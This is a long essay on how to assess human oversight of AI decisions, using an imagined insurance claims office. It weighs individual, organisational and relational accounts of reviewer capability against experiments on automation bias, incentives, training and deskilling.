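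The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit made a more abstract argument in *Group Agency* (2011), which starts from a puzzle about voting. Suppose the insurer refers disputed refusals to a panel of three. The insurer should pay if the customer's add-on was in force and a pipe burst.

| | Was the add-on in force? | Did a pipe burst? | Should the insurer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | Yes | Yes | Yes |
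| Joost | Yes | No | No |
| Ines | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's answers are consistent, but the majority answers contradict one another. The insurer pays nothing if the panel votes on the final question, but it pays if the panel votes on the two conditions and applies the rule, even though two of the three members would have refused. Changing the voting procedure reverses the decision without changing anyone's beliefs or skills.

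List and Pettit concluded that a group that wants consistent judgements cannot always adopt its members' majority view. It may have to hold a position that most members reject, and in that sense its judgement is its own. They did not suppose that groups have minds independent of their members, whose contributions still determine what the group thinks. The argument concerns consistency, and a consistent panel can still be wrong. It does imply that an assessor needs to examine a panel's procedure as well as its members.

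### Errors that appear only in the totals

A front-line reviewer cannot fix every problem with an AI system alone. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into real-time, systemic and compliance layers, each with its own staff, tools and rules. People in every layer monitor, assess risks, decide and intervene. The layers also exchange information, so a reviewer who notices a problem beyond their powers can refer it to someone who can change the system.

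One such problem is model drift, a change in an AI system's performance over time. Suppose each of the 40 reviewers handles 100 of the AI's refusals a month, and the share of refusals that are wrong doubles from 2% to 4%. A reviewer who corrects 70% of the wrong refusals would go from an average of 1.4 corrections a month to 2.8, a difference that chance could easily produce. Across the office, monthly corrections would rise from about 56 to 112. Random variation would normally account for only seven or eight either way, so the office could detect the drift from the total within a month.

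Although a defender of the individual view could say that the capability belongs to the analyst who reads the total, even a brilliant analyst would find nothing if the insurer threw away its corrections. The analyst also needs a route to somebody with the power to act. In a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist can override the AI on one scan, while a governance committee can restrict its use to certain groups of patients.

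Oversight may depend even more on the organisation when a system consists of many AI agents, programs that each carry out several steps on their own. The insurer might use one agent to examine photographs, another to interpret the policy and a third to negotiate with builders, with the agents exchanging messages faster than anyone can read them. Gaube and colleagues warn that interactions between agents can produce behaviour that is hard to interpret, and that real-time oversight of such systems may be infeasible. These systems may also need guardrails in place before deployment to limit what they can do.

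In the claims office, guardrails could include a cap on payouts made without human approval and a rule that stops all the agents if refusals suddenly rise. Reviewers cannot set these limits while checking individual claims, so the quality of oversight would depend more on decisions the insurer made in advance. How far this shift goes is uncertain, because Gaube and colleagues offer a framework and open questions here but do not measure when real-time checking stops working. People would also have to design the limits, and they could design them badly.

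### Two readers who each catch 70%

Many workplaces respond to imperfect checking by adding a second checker. Suppose two readers separately examine every AI recommendation, each catches 70% of errors, and the office corrects any error that either of them spots. If their misses are independent, 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of errors get past both readers, so the pair catches 91%.

Misses are often not independent. Both readers may have had the same training, or some errors may simply be hard to see. If m is each reader's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share of errors that both miss is

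m² + ρm(1 − m)

With m = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.09 + 0.21 × 0.5 = 0.195, so the pair catches 80.5%. The individual scores alone are consistent with a much wider range of catch rates.

| Correlation between misses | Errors both readers miss | Errors the pair catches |
|---|---|---|
| −0.43 | 0% | 100% |
| 0 | 9% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 80.5% |
| 1 | 30% | 70% |

In the top row, each reader catches everything the other misses, perhaps because one is an expert on pipes and the other on subsidence. In the bottom row, they miss the same errors, so the second reader adds nothing. Both readers score 70% in every row, so an assessor cannot tell from individual scores which row applies.

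Choosing staff by individual score can therefore make oversight worse. Suppose the insurer replaces two independent readers who each catch 70% with two who each catch 75% but whose misses correlate at 0.8. The pair's catch rate falls from 91% to about 79%.

Readers can also check less carefully when they know about each other. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they identified a risk that two designated overseers would each feel less responsible. If each reader therefore caught only 55% of errors, the pair would catch about 80%, even if their misses were independent. A second reader can also add false alarms. If each wrongly rejects 5% of sound recommendations, independently of the other, the pair wrongly rejects almost 10% of them.

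To find the correlation, the insurer could give both readers the same seeded errors and count how many both miss. Testing them on different sets would score each reader accurately but wouldn't show how much their misses overlap. If the second reader can normally see the first reader's decision, the second reader should see it in the test too, because this may be why both miss the same errors.

### Whether routines are only people's habits

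In management research, methodological individualists call for microfoundations, meaning explanations of an organisation's routines in terms of its members. Felin and Foss (2004), in *Organizational Routines*, accept that routines exist but object to starting an explanation from them. They argue that it is individuals who act, and that what looks like an organisation's routine may be a by-product of who works there and what those people want.

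The objection implies that the claims office's routines are only reviewers' habits, a log of corrections and a bonus scheme. Felin and Foss also complain that researchers spent two decades studying routines without agreeing on how to define or measure them. Researchers often identify a successful company and then credit its success to its capabilities, which makes the explanation impossible to test.

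Their point about self-selection is particularly relevant to assessment. Promising scientists have good reason to join the best laboratory, so its results may reflect who applies. Likewise, if careful reviewers prefer to work for the insurer, its high catch rate may have little to do with its procedures. This explanation fits aircraft carriers less well because the Navy rotates people through its ships, though it may still attract and select capable recruits overall.

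Jay Barney and Teppo Felin later emphasised aggregation, or how individual contributions combine into a collective result. This makes the dispute narrower than it first appears, because the two-reader calculation is itself an account of aggregation and does not assume a group mind. A complete record of which errors each reader missed would determine the pair's catch rate exactly, but the two 70% scores that an assessor of individuals would normally report cannot.

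A property can therefore be the right thing to measure even if it is reducible to facts about individuals. Forty reviewers form 780 pairs, each with its own correlation, and the senior reviewer, the software and the bonus scheme also affect the result. Placing 200 seeded errors in the ordinary flow of claims and counting how many get through would measure the combined result directly. It would also answer the complaint about definitions, since "the share of seeded errors that this workflow catches" is as clear as any individual score.

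Such a score describes the workflow as it was during the test. Becker and colleagues (2005) defend the study of routines, but note that a routine can persist only while the conditions that shape it are reasonably stable. These conditions include management's broad policies and the willingness of the people involved to do their part. If the insurer changed its bonus scheme the following month, the old catch rate might no longer apply, even with the same reviewers and manual.

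The demand for microfoundations is most convincing when something goes wrong. Suppose a repeat test shows that the workflow's catch rate has fallen from 85% to 75%. The reviewers may have stopped opening files, the senior reviewer may have too little time, or all of them may be missing the same new kind of error. The workflow score does not show which of these is the cause, so the insurer would have to examine what each person is doing and why.

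## The case that capability lies in the person and the working conditions together

Suppose the insurer updates its claims software so that reviewers can comment on a refusal but only a manager can reverse it, and the managers rarely read the comments. Marta still recognises 80% of the wrong refusals she sees, but she now stops almost none of them. A test of her knowledge would show no change, and the insurer's procedures look the same on paper because a person still reviews every claim.

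On the third view, "capable of overseeing" describes a relation between a person, a task and a setting. Marta was capable of overseeing pipe refusals in last week's office but isn't in this week's, even though she has forgotten nothing.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues treat risk reduction as the main purpose of oversight and derive what an overseer needs from that purpose. A person can reliably avert a risk only if some available action would avert it (causal power) and the person knows about that action (epistemic access), can carry it out (self-control) and wants to (fitting intentions). They count an overseer as effective only when all four conditions hold.

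Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The designer has to build a way to intervene, and the employer has to let the reviewer use it and then act on the result. How much power is enough depends on the job. The overseer of a factory robot may need a stop button, while staff using a tool that assesses university applicants may only need to be able to disregard its advice. Sterz and colleagues don't count "pseudo-options" as causal power, such as a stop button that doesn't work or an action that the workplace ignores by default. Marta's comment box is a pseudo-option. An unattractive option still counts, so a reviewer who would lose part of a bonus by overriding the system has causal power.

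Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to choose the right action. The reviewer brings knowledge of household policies, the employer provides training and time to read the file, and the designer decides what appears on the screen. Sterz and colleagues point out that the requirements listed in Article 14 of the AI Act cover understanding a system's output but do not mention its input. The input matters in the claims office, where a reviewer who could see that the system never received the page listing the add-ons would know at once to distrust the refusal.

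Self-control, the ability to choose any of the available actions and follow through, depends on both the person and the job. Severe lack of sleep can remove it, and so can the way an employer designs the work. Sterz and colleagues describe someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander.

An overseer with fitting intentions wants to reduce risks while giving proper weight to other people's interests. The overseer brings these intentions, but the employer can undermine them. For example, a personnel manager who must prevent unfair hiring and also invite only the strongest candidates has conflicting duties. Requiring overseers to file a report after each override might make them more careful, or it might lead them to let errors through for fear that they could not justify a correction. The AI Act barely addresses intentions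 because it regulates people's actions rather than their motives.

Sterz and colleagues also list 16 factors that help or hinder overseers. Five concern the system's design, six the person and five the work environment. They judge that 14 of the 16 affect epistemic access, but that none of the design features affects self-control or intentions. The last claim seems too simple, because a screen that opens with "approve" already selected could easily make a reviewer less attentive. They acknowledge that parts of the mapping need considerable empirical research.

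Sterz and colleagues argue that competence makes a person more likely to meet their four conditions for effective oversight, but it is not one of the conditions, and a competent person can still lack power or time. They do not say how much of each condition is enough in a given job, so an assessor using their account would have to set the pass mark.

### What counts as capability

Gaube and colleagues build on these conditions and define "oversight capability" as the capacity of overseers to intervene. It has five parts: authority, relevant skills, willingness, situation awareness (a correct understanding of what is going on) and coordination with others who share the work. Coordination has no direct counterpart in the four conditions, which describe one overseer at a time. Even this broad definition leaves out some working conditions, because Gaube and colleagues separately treat "intervention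 feasibility", which is whether an intervention is available and viable given its effort, cost and urgency.

A skilled reviewer without override rights counts as incapable under this definition, because it includes authority, but would count as capable under one that considers only skills. "Capability state" leaves out authority, so it is closer to the skills definition. The software update removed Marta's oversight capability without changing her capability state.

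The difference can matter in law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits decisions that significantly affect people from being based solely on automated processing. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) explains that official guidelines accept human involvement as meaningful only if the person has both the authority and the competence to change the decision. If Marta can only comment, the insurer's refusals might count as solely automated, however skilled she is. The law allows exceptions, for instance where a contract requires automation, but customers can then ask for a human review, which must meet the same standard. Levitina argues that organisations should treat the human and the algorithm as parts of one decision process, and should set and check standards for the human part too.

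Philosophers distinguish between general and specific abilities, and this distinction partly reconciles the two definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet. She keeps her general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability, because she is in no position to serve. Marta likewise still has the general ability to correct refusals but has lost the specific one. An employer choosing whom to hire would want to know about the general ability, while a customer with a burst pipe depends on the specific one.

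### Sen's conversion factors

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen drew a similar distinction to compare how well people are able to live. He objected to judging this by what people own, because two people with the same goods may be able to do very different things with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) uses the example of a bicycle. How much mobility a bicycle gives depends on whether the owner is fit and has learned to ride, whether local custom allows women to cycle, and whether there are decent roads. Sen called these personal, social and environmental "conversion factors". In his usage, a capability is the real opportunity that results from all these factors, not just an ability inside the person.

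In *Creating Capabilities*, the philosopher Nussbaum (2011) distinguished "internal capabilities", a person's trained traits and skills, from "combined capabilities", which are those skills together with the social, political and economic conditions that allow the person to use them. She observed that many societies educate people well enough to speak about politics and then repress political speech. The insurer has done something similar to Marta. Nussbaum also described the reverse, a society that is open to participation but doesn't educate its people, which resembles an office that gives every reviewer an override button but no training.

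Sen and Nussbaum were writing about freedom and justice, so their concept of capability is only partly comparable to that of Gaube and colleagues. For Sen and Nussbaum, someone who is able to vote but chooses not to still has the capability. Gaube and colleagues include willingness in their definition, so a reviewer who could override the AI but never bothers to would lack the capability. This definition suits the workplace better, since an insurer needs its reviewers to correct errors and has little reason to protect their freedom not to.

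| Reviewer | Skills definition | Gaube and colleagues' definition | Combined capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, but has no override rights | Capable | Not capable | Not capable |
| Skilled and authorised, but unwilling | Capable | Not capable | Capable |
| Skilled, authorised and willing, but each override takes an hour that the quota does not allow | Capable | Capable, but intervention is not feasible | Not capable |
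| Authorised and willing, but unskilled | Not capable | Not capable | Not capable |

### Joint cognitive systems

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods came to the relational view from engineering. In 1983 they proposed that a person and a machine that solve problems together form a "joint cognitive system", which pursues goals and adjusts its actions. The University of St Andrews' *Cognitive Systems Engineering* describes this system as the field's basic unit of analysis. Engineers who use it ask what the person and machine do together, and why.

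In the 1985 article *Cognitive Technologies*, Woods examined an imaginary computer consultant that closely resembles the insurer's software. The user supplies data, the program offers a solution, and the user accepts or overrides it. The builders judge the program by whether its solutions are usually correct. Woods argued that this design reduces the user to gathering data and filtering out bad solutions, and that researchers knew very little about how well people could do this filtering.

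Woods also doubted that users could override the program in practice. People who refer a problem to a human specialist generally hand over both the authority to decide and the responsibility for the result. The user of the computer consultant keeps the responsibility but has little part in reaching the solution. Woods called this a "double-bind" and warned that users might either reject all the program's solutions or, if the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them, accept them all.

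Woods therefore wanted designers to judge the person and machine by their joint performance, which should be better than either could achieve alone. Joint performance can also be worse than the machine's alone, as it was when Marta overturned 190 sound recommendations to stop 40 errors. Woods drew on models in which joint performance depends mainly on how readily the machine reports a problem, how busy the user is and how the user monitors the machine.

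According to *Work with technology some fundamental issues*, the boundary of a joint system may depend on the purpose of the investigation, and it often has to include management, training and safety policies. In the claims office, the joint system could be Marta and her screen or the whole office. If it is the whole office, the relational view comes close to the organisational one. An assessor should set the boundary before the test, because otherwise the insurer could explain away any low score by blaming something outside it.

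Researchers have had much the same dispute about situation awareness. In *Is situation awareness all in the mind?*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues compared three accounts, which place it in people's minds, in the objects they use, or in the interaction between the two. They concluded that the interactive account, which analyses the whole system of people and technology, gave the most comprehensive explanation, though it may do little to help a manager decide what to change.

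### Finding out what to fix

The main objection to the relational view is that it leaves a manager unsure what to change. If she learns only that Joost catches 50% of errors under the office's present conditions, she cannot tell whether to train him, give him more time per claim or redesign the screen. Under the individual view she would at least know whom to train, and under the organisational view she would know which procedure to examine.

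She needs several relational scores for the same person to answer her question. The insurer could test each reviewer with seeded errors under their usual conditions, then again with twice as much time and the customer's add-ons on the screen. The catch rates below are invented.

| | Usual conditions | Better conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Marta | 80% | 85% |
| Joost | 50% | 80% |
| Ines | 50% | 55% |

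Joost and Ines score the same under usual conditions. With enough time and information, Joost finds most errors, so the insurer should change his working conditions. Ines still misses almost half of them, so she probably needs training.

The relational view is useful when conditions affect people differently, as they do in this example. Marta leads Joost by 30 points in one setting and by 5 in the other, so neither gap alone measures how much better she is. If better conditions raised everyone's catch rate by 10 points, the insurer could give each reviewer a personal score and make the same allowance for conditions, and the ranking would be the same in every setting.

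With 50 seeded errors in each setting, the standard error of a change in one person's score is 9 or 10 points for Joost and Ines, so Joost's gain is clear but Ines may not have improved at all. The insurer should also count false alarms. Because two conditions changed at once, the insurer would have to try the extra time and the new screen separately to find out which of them helped Joost. Woods similarly advised designers to find the bottleneck in the existing system before building anything, or they might solve the wrong problem.

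Marta has lost her override rights, but the insurer could still compare what she would have decided with what the customer received. If her decisions are right as often as before but the wrong refusals still go out, she needs the authority to override the system rather than a training course.

No test can completely separate the person from the conditions. Nussbaum noted that people usually acquire internal capabilities by using them and may lose them without the chance to use them, although she still found the distinction useful for diagnosis. If Marta spends two years unable to reverse a refusal, she may stop looking for mistakes, and her catch rate would not recover immediately once her override rights were restored.

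### Where the three views disagree

Someone could accept much of each view and still be unsure what to assess. The choice depends on three questions that evidence can help answer.

How long an individual's score stays informative depends partly on how strongly an employer's policies change what individuals do. If reviewers keep the same habits when their quotas, software defaults and authority change, their scores will stay informative for a long time, even after they change employers. If they behave very differently after a new quota, their scores will soon be out of date, and an assessor would do better to examine the quota as well.

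The views also differ on what can be inferred from a score. The individual view suggests that an assessor can judge an office by its reviewers' scores. The example of the two readers who miss the same errors shows how this can fail, but not how often it fails in real workplaces. Inferring that a reviewer is good because the office is good can also be wrong. On the relational view, even a reviewer's score from one office may not apply in another.

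Finally, it is unclear whether assessments of a whole organisation predict its conduct. The organisational view gives regulators a reason to rate a firm's policies, staffing and records, but those ratings are useful only if highly rated firms let fewer AI errors through. If they do not, a regulator would learn more from a test that plants errors in the AI's output to see whether they are caught.

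## How much organisational policy changes what individuals do

Suppose the insurer relaxes its quota, so that Joost has four minutes for each claim instead of 90 seconds. The effect of this policy on Joost is the chance that he catches a given AI error with four minutes, minus the chance that he would have caught it with 90 seconds:

effect = P(catch | four minutes) − P(catch | 90 seconds)

The larger such differences are, the sooner an individual's score goes out of date.

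### Checking and detecting

To catch an error, a reviewer has to check the claim and then recognise what is wrong with it. The chance of a catch is therefore a product:

P(catch) = P(check) × P(detect | check)

A reviewer who detects 90% of the errors in the insurance claims she checks, but whose quota leaves her time to check only 40% of claims, catches 0.40 × 0.90 = 36% of all errors. A colleague who detects only 60%, but whose looser quota lets her check 90% of claims, catches 54%. A test of insurance knowledge would rank the first reviewer higher, although she misses more errors overall.

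The product also shows which policy would help each reviewer more. Training the first reviewer to perfect detection would raise her catch rate only from 36% to 40%, while giving her time to check another 10% of claims would raise it to 45%. For her colleague, raising detection by 10 percentage points would add 9 points to the catch rate, while raising the share of claims checked by 10 points would add 6.

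A policy can increase the share of claims a reviewer checks while reducing the share of errors she detects in them. Suppose a reviewer goes from checking 40% of claims to 90%, but reads each file faster, so her detection rate falls from 90% to 60%. Her overall catch rate rises by 18 points, from 36% to 54%. When each change is weighted by the average of the other rate's old and new values, the extra checking adds 37.5 points and the faster reading removes 19.5. An insurer that only counted opened files would see the increase in checking but miss the drop in detection.

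Both probabilities refer to claims on which the AI is wrong. A reviewer short of time may open only the files that look suspicious, in which case the share of all files she opens will understate how often she checks the ones the AI got wrong. The insurer can measure both probabilities by planting errors in some files and logging which of those she opens.

### Paying people to check

Someone who is better than the AI at a task may still have good reason to accept its answer, because working the case out takes effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express this as a rule. A person who wants the best result for themselves accepts the AI's answer when

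P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

Here P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the person are right, λ is the cost of the effort, γ is the reward for a correct decision and β is the penalty for a wrong one. If γ and β are both 1 and λ is 0.2, the last term is 0.1. A reviewer who would be right 90% of the time will then accept the answer of a system that is right only 82% of the time. The rule assumes that people are fully informed and self-interested, which few are. But because a tighter quota raises λ, the rule explains how a quota can lead people to over-rely on an AI that they know is worse than they are.

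An employer could offset the cost with a bonus, θ, for each correct answer that a person works out alone. The distortion disappears when θ = λ/P_H, or about 0.22 in the example. Holstein and colleagues tested two such bonuses on 180 online participants, who had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. Participants saw the AI's answer and confidence for each photograph, then chose whether to accept the answer or sort the photograph themselves. One group earned a reward for every correct answer. The other two earned a smaller reward, plus a bonus for correct answers they worked out themselves. One of these groups could earn the bonus on every photograph, the other only where the AI was unsure. Participants in all three groups could earn at most £1.80 each.

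| | Reward only | Bonus on every photograph | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Correct overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The bonuses changed behaviour a great deal but barely changed accuracy, partly because some participants clicked "solve" and then typed in the AI's answer to collect the money. Participants clicked "solve" and gave the same answer as the AI in 45.4% of responses when every photograph carried a bonus, against 17.3% when none did. Some of those matches must be honest agreement, since people who solve more photographs will also reach the AI's answer more often, but several participants wrote that they had copied the AI's answer for the bonus.

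Holstein and colleagues report that both changes in overall accuracy were statistically significant, but this is hard to accept. Each change was about a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people per group, a difference of that size would normally give a t-statistic of about 0.5, but they report 5 and 6. The same caution applies to the gain on photographs where people usually beat the AI. The fall in reliance was more than ten times larger than the accuracy changes, measured in standard deviations, and would be significant even under a much stricter test.

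Two other experiments found no benefit from paying for accuracy. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports, and offered half of them a bonus of £0.75 if they finished in the most accurate 10%. The offer had no clear effect on accuracy or on the number of errors they missed, though the bonus may have been too small or too hard to win. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) offered human raters a more generous bonus of an extra hour's pay if they completed at least six ratings and got 80% of them right. It did not raise their accuracy significantly or reduce over-reliance, and it reduced the benefit they got from AI assistance.

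These results suggest that money can make people check more, but they don't show whether the extra checking catches more errors. The experiments used short tasks with small sums at stake. A salaried reviewer whose yearly bonus depends on closed claims has a much stronger incentive, and it is an incentive to check less, so the experiments are weak evidence of how large its effect would be.

### The cost of a correction and the pressure of time

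Beck and colleagues also varied how much work a correction involved. Half the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the right one. The second group made fewer corrections. They accepted more of the wrong figures but rejected fewer of the correct ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. This difference in accuracy disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for the participants' characteristics.

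The extra step thus shifted response bias, and a requirement to report every override might do the same. Assessors who measured only the catch rate would think such a rule harmful, but they would see no harm in it if they measured only overall accuracy.

There is less evidence on time limits. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on decisions in pathology, simulated time pressure and found that it seemed to make automation bias more severe when it occurred. In those cases, participants' performance dropped further than the time limit alone would explain. However, the experiment produced few cases of automation bias, and time pressure did not clearly make them more frequent. AI assistance reduced the general decline in performance under time pressure. A hospital that looks only at average accuracy might therefore conclude that its doctors can safely work faster with AI, although they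 could be doing worse when the AI is wrong.

A simulated countdown is a poor substitute for a real quota. It lasts minutes, and participants have no backlog the next morning and no months in which to learn which checks they can skip without their manager noticing. A randomised test of a real quota would be far more informative, but the recent experimental work does not appear to include one.

### Who answers for the result

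Accountability was among the first policies that researchers tried against automation bias. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in 2000 that participants in a simulated flight task made fewer automation bias errors when held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This is encouraging for employers, although explaining a result to an experimenter once is different from answering to the same manager every week.

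*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, examines how a firm's choice of words can shift responsibility. In the experiment, 813 human resources and finance managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. The documents were the same for everyone, but some managers read that they came from an AI tool, others that they came from "ALEX-3", an AI employee on their team, and others that they came from a human employee called Alex.

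Across all the managers, the label made no detectable difference. Review accuracy, a score that combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that were justified, was 48% with the "AI tool" label and less than half a percentage point lower with the "AI employee" label. But among managers whose own firms already listed AI agents on their organisational charts, the "AI employee" label lowered accuracy by about 7 points, from 44%. Requests for further review rose by 22 points, from 50%, even though an unnecessary request cost the manager money. These managers also assigned themselves 9 points less of the responsibility.

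The subgroup result deserves less weight than the headline gives it. About 23% of the managers in the initial survey worked at firms with AI agents on their charts. If the share was similar among those who completed the experiment, the subgroup contained fewer than 200 people, divided among three labels. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary from the consulting firm whose research institute employs several of the researchers, reports that managers found 18% fewer errors and attributes the figure to a study of more than 1,200 managers. It doesn't mention that fewer managers took part in the experiment or that the figure applies to only one subgroup.

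It may also matter who or what assesses the work. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) reports an online experiment with a real work task, in which some workers were told that an AI would assess them and others that people would. Those told it would be an AI produced more output, but of lower quality for a given quantity, and made more use of outside tools, including language models. If the insurer had software grade its reviewers, they might close more claims but check them less carefully, though the experiment did not study the review of AI output.

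MIT's Industrial Performance Center (MIT IPC, 2026) suggests that employers plant random errors and reward workers according to how well they catch them. This would tie accountability to catches rather than visible effort, and so avoid the trick that Holstein's participants used. The proposal has not been tested in a trial.

There is even less experimental evidence on the effect of authority to override. None of the experiments above varied that authority or staffing. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, notes that people may hold back from overriding a system for fear that it later proves right. Its example is Durham police in England, where officers kept the final decision about suspects but frequently followed an algorithm's risk rating. The case shows that formal authority can go unused, but not how much a change in authority would have altered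 the officers' decisions, because there were no comparable officers under a different rule.

### Training and experience

Training should mainly improve detection, because it teaches people what errors look like, but it can also persuade them to check. In a trial described in NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme worked through six fictitious cases with optional help from ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to receive advice with serious errors inserted. About 70% of physicians in each group consulted the AI, and those who received the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether it helped, only that 20 hours of training did not stop flawed advice from lowering their scores.

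Long professional experience seems to protect better than a short course, though still incompletely. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews the standard reference, a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

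| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups performed almost equally well, with a gap of less than 3 points between the least and most experienced. An employer that tested its radiologists only on such cases would miss a gap of about 26 points in how well they resisted wrong suggestions. The suggestions were simulated, and far more of them were wrong than a hospital would tolerate in a product it used, so the figures are not estimates of error rates in a clinic.

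Later breast-imaging research supports the role of experience. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* compared doctors at two levels of radiological training in a randomised experiment with written cases. Doctors at the higher level had about one eleventh the odds of automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). The exact size of this effect is doubtful because the study had only 20 residents and used no real images. The experimenters also could not assign experience, and doctors who reach a senior level differ from beginners in more than years of training.

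The clearest comparison of different instructions is in a much older report to NASA, Skitka's *Automation*. It describes two experiments in which students monitored a simulated flight using gauges that were always right and an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. In the first, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same events. The aided students still did better over all 100 events, because the aid was usually right.

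In the second experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Some learned that they *could* verify the aid's instructions and others that they *must*. A third group also learned about two typical errors: missing what the aid fails to announce and obeying it when it is wrong. Of six wrong instructions, the "could" group followed 3.84 on average, the "must" group 3.31, and the group that learned about the errors 2.59. Neither an on-screen prompt to verify nor a second crew member had a detectable effect.

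Skitka concluded that the rule to verify made no difference. With roughly 32 crews in each group, the data are also compatible with a modest benefit, so "no detectable effect" would be a safer conclusion. Still, the rule did less than an explanation of how people make mistakes, even though a rule is what an employer would find easiest to write down.

None of the measures reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed. An omission, unlike a wrong instruction, gives people nothing to check. In the claims office, a wrong refusal appears in Joost's queue with a recommendation attached, but if the AI fails to flag that a family's house is unsafe to live in, nothing on the screen prompts him to look. A training course that helps people catch wrong recommendations may not help them catch omissions.

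Students and online workers may be more prone to automation bias because they have no stake in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) supports this. It counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from an online marketplace on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. All four studies without the bias had experts doing tasks from their own field, and three others with that design found only weak evidence of it. But this pattern should not be relied on too heavily, because the participants in the mammography experiment were also experts working in their own field, and many still followed wrong suggestions.

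### How often the AI is wrong

A reviewer who sees an error every few days has less reason to keep looking than one who sees an error every few minutes, and may stop. There is little direct evidence on this. Beck and colleagues made the AI's first three suggestions correct for half of their participants and wrong for the other half, which made no difference to how well people judged the next seven. Three examples may be too few to change anyone's opinion of an AI, or participants may have examined each table afresh.

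Four of those next seven suggestions were wrong for every participant, and no insurer would buy a system that made so many errors. In the claims office, where 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, reviewers see on average 19 sound recommendations for every bad one. Wiles and colleagues planted errors in every document, and 30% of the later suggestions in the mammography experiment were wrong. These designs save time, because a researcher who used a realistic error rate would need thousands of cases. But they don't show how people behave after a month in which the AI has been right every time, and people may catch a different share of errors in an office with a more reliable system.

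How many errors reviewers catch also depends on the type of error. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study corrected 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. If a supplier's update removed the simple mistakes and left the conceptual ones, the reviewers' overall catch rate would fall even if the reviewers and their employer's policies stayed the same.

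### Effects on skill

The effects described so far are on decisions people make with the AI present. An employer's decision to introduce AI, and how it does so, may also change what people can do without it.

The best-known evidence from a real workplace is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish endoscopy centres, summarised in *Three Ceilings* (Bauer, 2026). Before the centres began to use AI routinely, doctors found adenomas, growths in the colon that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 unassisted examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 examinations done without AI (22.4%). After adjustment for other differences, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (95% confidence interval 11% to 47%).

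Because the study is observational, anything else that changed when the AI arrived could be responsible for the decline. Doctors may have been busier, or the patients still examined without AI may have been less likely to have adenomas once others were having assisted examinations. Statistical adjustment can only correct for differences that were recorded. Even if AI did cause the decline, we can't tell from the figures whether doctors had lost skill or had just become less attentive, which they might reverse more quickly. The result gives hospitals good reason to monitor unassisted performance, but it is weak evidence that detection would fall by 6 points elsewhere.

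In a randomised school experiment by Bastani and colleagues, classes with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 0.137 higher in practice than classes without AI, but 0.054 lower on the later exam. By a standard method, the p-value for that loss is 0.020, which would usually count as evidence of harm. The AI tutor tested in the same experiment left exam scores almost unchanged.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues obtained the same estimate of the loss but were less confident in it. The experiment had 2,848 observations, but it assigned AI access by classroom, and there were only 44 classrooms. Six of the 13 classrooms with unrestricted access had teachers who taught no class in another group, so nobody could compare classes with and without the AI under the same teacher. Two methods designed for small numbers of groups gave p-values of 0.112 and 0.104, and a 95% confidence interval from a loss of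 0.124 to a gain of 0.015. Without the adjustment for teachers, the estimated loss shrank to 0.020. Exam scores may have fallen a lot or not at all, and the difference between the tutor and unrestricted access is uncertain for the same reason. The gains during practice remained clear under every method.

In the experiment by Vicente and colleagues, medical students who had practised with the simulated adviser later erred 26% of the time on the cases it had got wrong, compared with 1% for students who had practised without it. On new, ambiguous cases, they chose the answer that fitted the adviser's error 76% of the time, compared with 39% for the other students. If this carries over to the claims office, a reviewer who has worked for years with software that misses add-ons may go on missing them at an insurer whose software catches them.

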